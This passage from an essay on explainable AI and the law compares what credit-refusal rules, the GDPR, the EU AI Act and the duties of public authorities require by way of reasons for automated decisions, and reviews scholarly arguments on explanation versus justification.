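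The figures of 12 and 4 are exactly the SHAP scores for the points system, so attribution scores suit this duty well, at least for simple models. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender has to choose an attribution method, and different methods may rank different factors first. Neither the Act nor the regulation exempts lenders whose models are hard to explain.

A counterfactual is less suitable because the easiest change for the applicant may involve a factor that wasn't a principal reason. A language model that writes the notice could also give the wrong reason, for instance by citing the debt when the decision was based on the branch manager's note.

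These requirements concern explanatory reasons. If debt was the main factor in a bank's decision, a notice stating this is accurate even if the bank's debt limit is unreasonable.

### Reasons from public authorities

Governments have to do more. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) describes the duty of public administrations to give reasons as a general principle of law in the EU and its member states. An authority doesn't have to answer every argument a person makes, but it must set out the facts and legal considerations "having decisive importance for the decision".

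If a public lending agency in an EU country refused the loan, it would have to state the size of the debt and the rule that makes the debt a ground for refusal. The agency presents this rule as making the refusal lawful, so the duty requires it to try to give a normative reason. It may fail, since an authority can state its grounds clearly and still lose in court because they were bad. But even bad grounds, once stated, give the court something to examine. If Valley, the lender that illegally counted student debt, had been a public authority, it would have had to name a legal basis for counting it, and there wasn't one.

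A technical record can supply the legal considerations only if someone has written them down. The table shows how far each kind of material would satisfy the four duties.

| Duty | Complete log | Attribution scores | Counterfactual | Statement of policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Not enough, because it is unintelligible | Could support a plain explanation | May be enough | Not enough without the applicant's data |
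| AI Act, Article 86 | Can show the system's role | Can help identify the main elements | Can help identify the main elements | Not enough without details of the case |
| US credit refusals | Not enough | Can help select the principal reasons | May name the wrong factors | Not enough |
| EU public authorities | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Enough only if it gives the legal grounds and the agency adds the decisive facts |

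### What legal reason-giving is for

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four purposes of legal requirements to give reasons. Giving reasons improves decisions, because a judge who has to write an opinion may discover that she can't defend the result she first favoured. It respects the autonomy of the people affected by treating them as capable of assessing the reasons. It supports due process, because people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it. Finally, it strengthens the authority of the whole system by making decision-makers accountable, helping the public to see their decisions as legitimate, and showing others how to act in future.

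Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think the most important effect of giving reasons is on the decision-maker. Part of their evidence is that jurors generally give no reasons, and the law relies on long discussion and the need for a unanimous verdict to keep their judgement in check. This suggests that the law can do without reasons when something else restrains the people deciding. However, they also mention other possible explanations for why jurors give no reasons, such as that twelve people may agree on a verdict but not on why.

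Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanation tools do little for the first three functions. Calculating an attribution score doesn't cause a model to revise its output, and it is doubtful that a calculation can show respect for anyone. Most people can't easily use a chart of feature scores to challenge a decision, because they can't interpret it. The lender also chooses the explanation method, and it may want the refusal to stand. The tools are good at strengthening authority because explanations increase trust, but this is dangerous if the system doesn't deserve that trust. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a review of several decades of research up to 2017, which found growing interest in explanations that persuade and satisfy users, while interest in showing how systems worked had levelled off or declined.

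The point about improving decisions is convincing for explanations that have no effect on the model, but weaker for systems such as GRACE, where explicit rules restrict what the agent can do. An explanation may also influence the people who build and run a system, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept, though they want evidence of this. They are too pessimistic about due process. Anyone can understand that a debt below £7,000 would have got them the loan, and the Court of Justice has since said that such information may be enough.

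### Whether a right to reasons asks too much

Taylor argues that a right to explanation may demand the impossible, starting from why people want explanations. They want to check that decisions are fair, to protect their own interests, and to find out whether a system is harming society. For some of these purposes, knowing which factors made a difference is enough. A mortgage applicant who learns that a short loan history led to a refusal can start building a longer one.

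For other purposes, the applicant also needs to know *why* loan history made a difference. The lender may use it as a sign that someone handles credit responsibly, or only because it is correlated with being rich. The second would be less fair and could entrench inequality. To tell which it is, the applicant needs the motivation and justification for using that factor. Taylor sees three problems with a right to this information:

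- In complicated systems, it may be impossible to identify reliably even the factors that made a difference.
- It may make no sense to ask an automated system for its reasons. Taylor compares it to asking a cloud to explain why it rained.
- Companies would have to be far more open about automated decisions than anyone ever required of bank managers, so the case for the right would have to be very strong.

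One reply is that an explanation only has to exist in principle, even if nobody can find it yet. Taylor rejects this because the purpose was to help actual people. Another reply, based on London's point about unexplained treatments, is to exempt fields such as medicine. A third is that the reasons of the company that uses a system can count as the system's own. Taylor answers that companies usually keep these secret too.

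The reply about companies is stronger than Taylor acknowledges. Companies choose to keep secrets, and the law can limit that choice, as the Court of Justice did when it required companies to show alleged trade secrets to a regulator or court. A bank's managers can explain why they let a model use loan history, even if nobody can explain the model's weights. They may know only that loan history improved the predictions, but that would still be informative.

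The first problem is also smaller for a bank that can rerun its decisions, changing one input at a time. This identifies factors that made a difference, although the complete list may be too long to be useful. The third problem remains. Public authorities already have to give reasons, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that private companies have no general duty to do so, and that imposing one would be costly.

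Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a lender's decisions consistently favour the rich, that is reason enough to object to them, whatever happens inside the model. This would work well for detecting discrimination across thousands of loans, but it would not tell one applicant that the bank had the wrong figure for their debt, or what to change before applying again. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

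### What decision subjects want to know

*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) argues that affected people mainly want to know whether a decision was right. People tend to treat an automated system as acting on the intentions of the organisation behind it. They therefore ask what the system is for, whom it benefits and whether they agree with its aims, and they can't answer these questions from a list of the features that influenced the decision.

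The cited studies support this only indirectly. Langer and colleagues identified fairness, informed consent and morality among the main concerns of people affected by automated decisions. In 2024, Weitz and colleagues held workshops with public-sector users of AI systems and found that social norms and cultural values were essential for judging whether a system matched the users' own values. But the people who use a system may not want the same information as the people it assesses.

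In a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues, members of a local community helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. They chose how much weight it should give to factors such as income, access to food and travel time. According to Kolářová and Schmude, this made them more willing to accept decisions that sent the food to someone else. However, these participants had helped set the priorities, and a refused borrower who only reads about the bank's priorities might react differently.

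As Kolářová and Schmude describe these studies, none asked people to choose between an explanation and a justification. They add that earlier collections of people's information needs did not separate the two, and they recommend research that does.

They also designed two sample justifications for a system that the Austrian employment agency had planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Austria stopped its deployment in 2020. One gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm someone. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency said had guided the design. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding another sheet on whether the system follows those principles in practice.

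A bank could similarly publish the calculation behind its 20 per cent limit and admit that many of the people it refuses would have repaid. Article 86, the GDPR and the American credit rules don't clearly require a bank to provide anything like this. Kolářová and Schmude warn that such a sheet can mislead, because an organisation can write an appealing account of its values while its system discriminates. They therefore want people to get explanations as well, and an easy way to request a review when a decision doesn't seem to fit the stated values.
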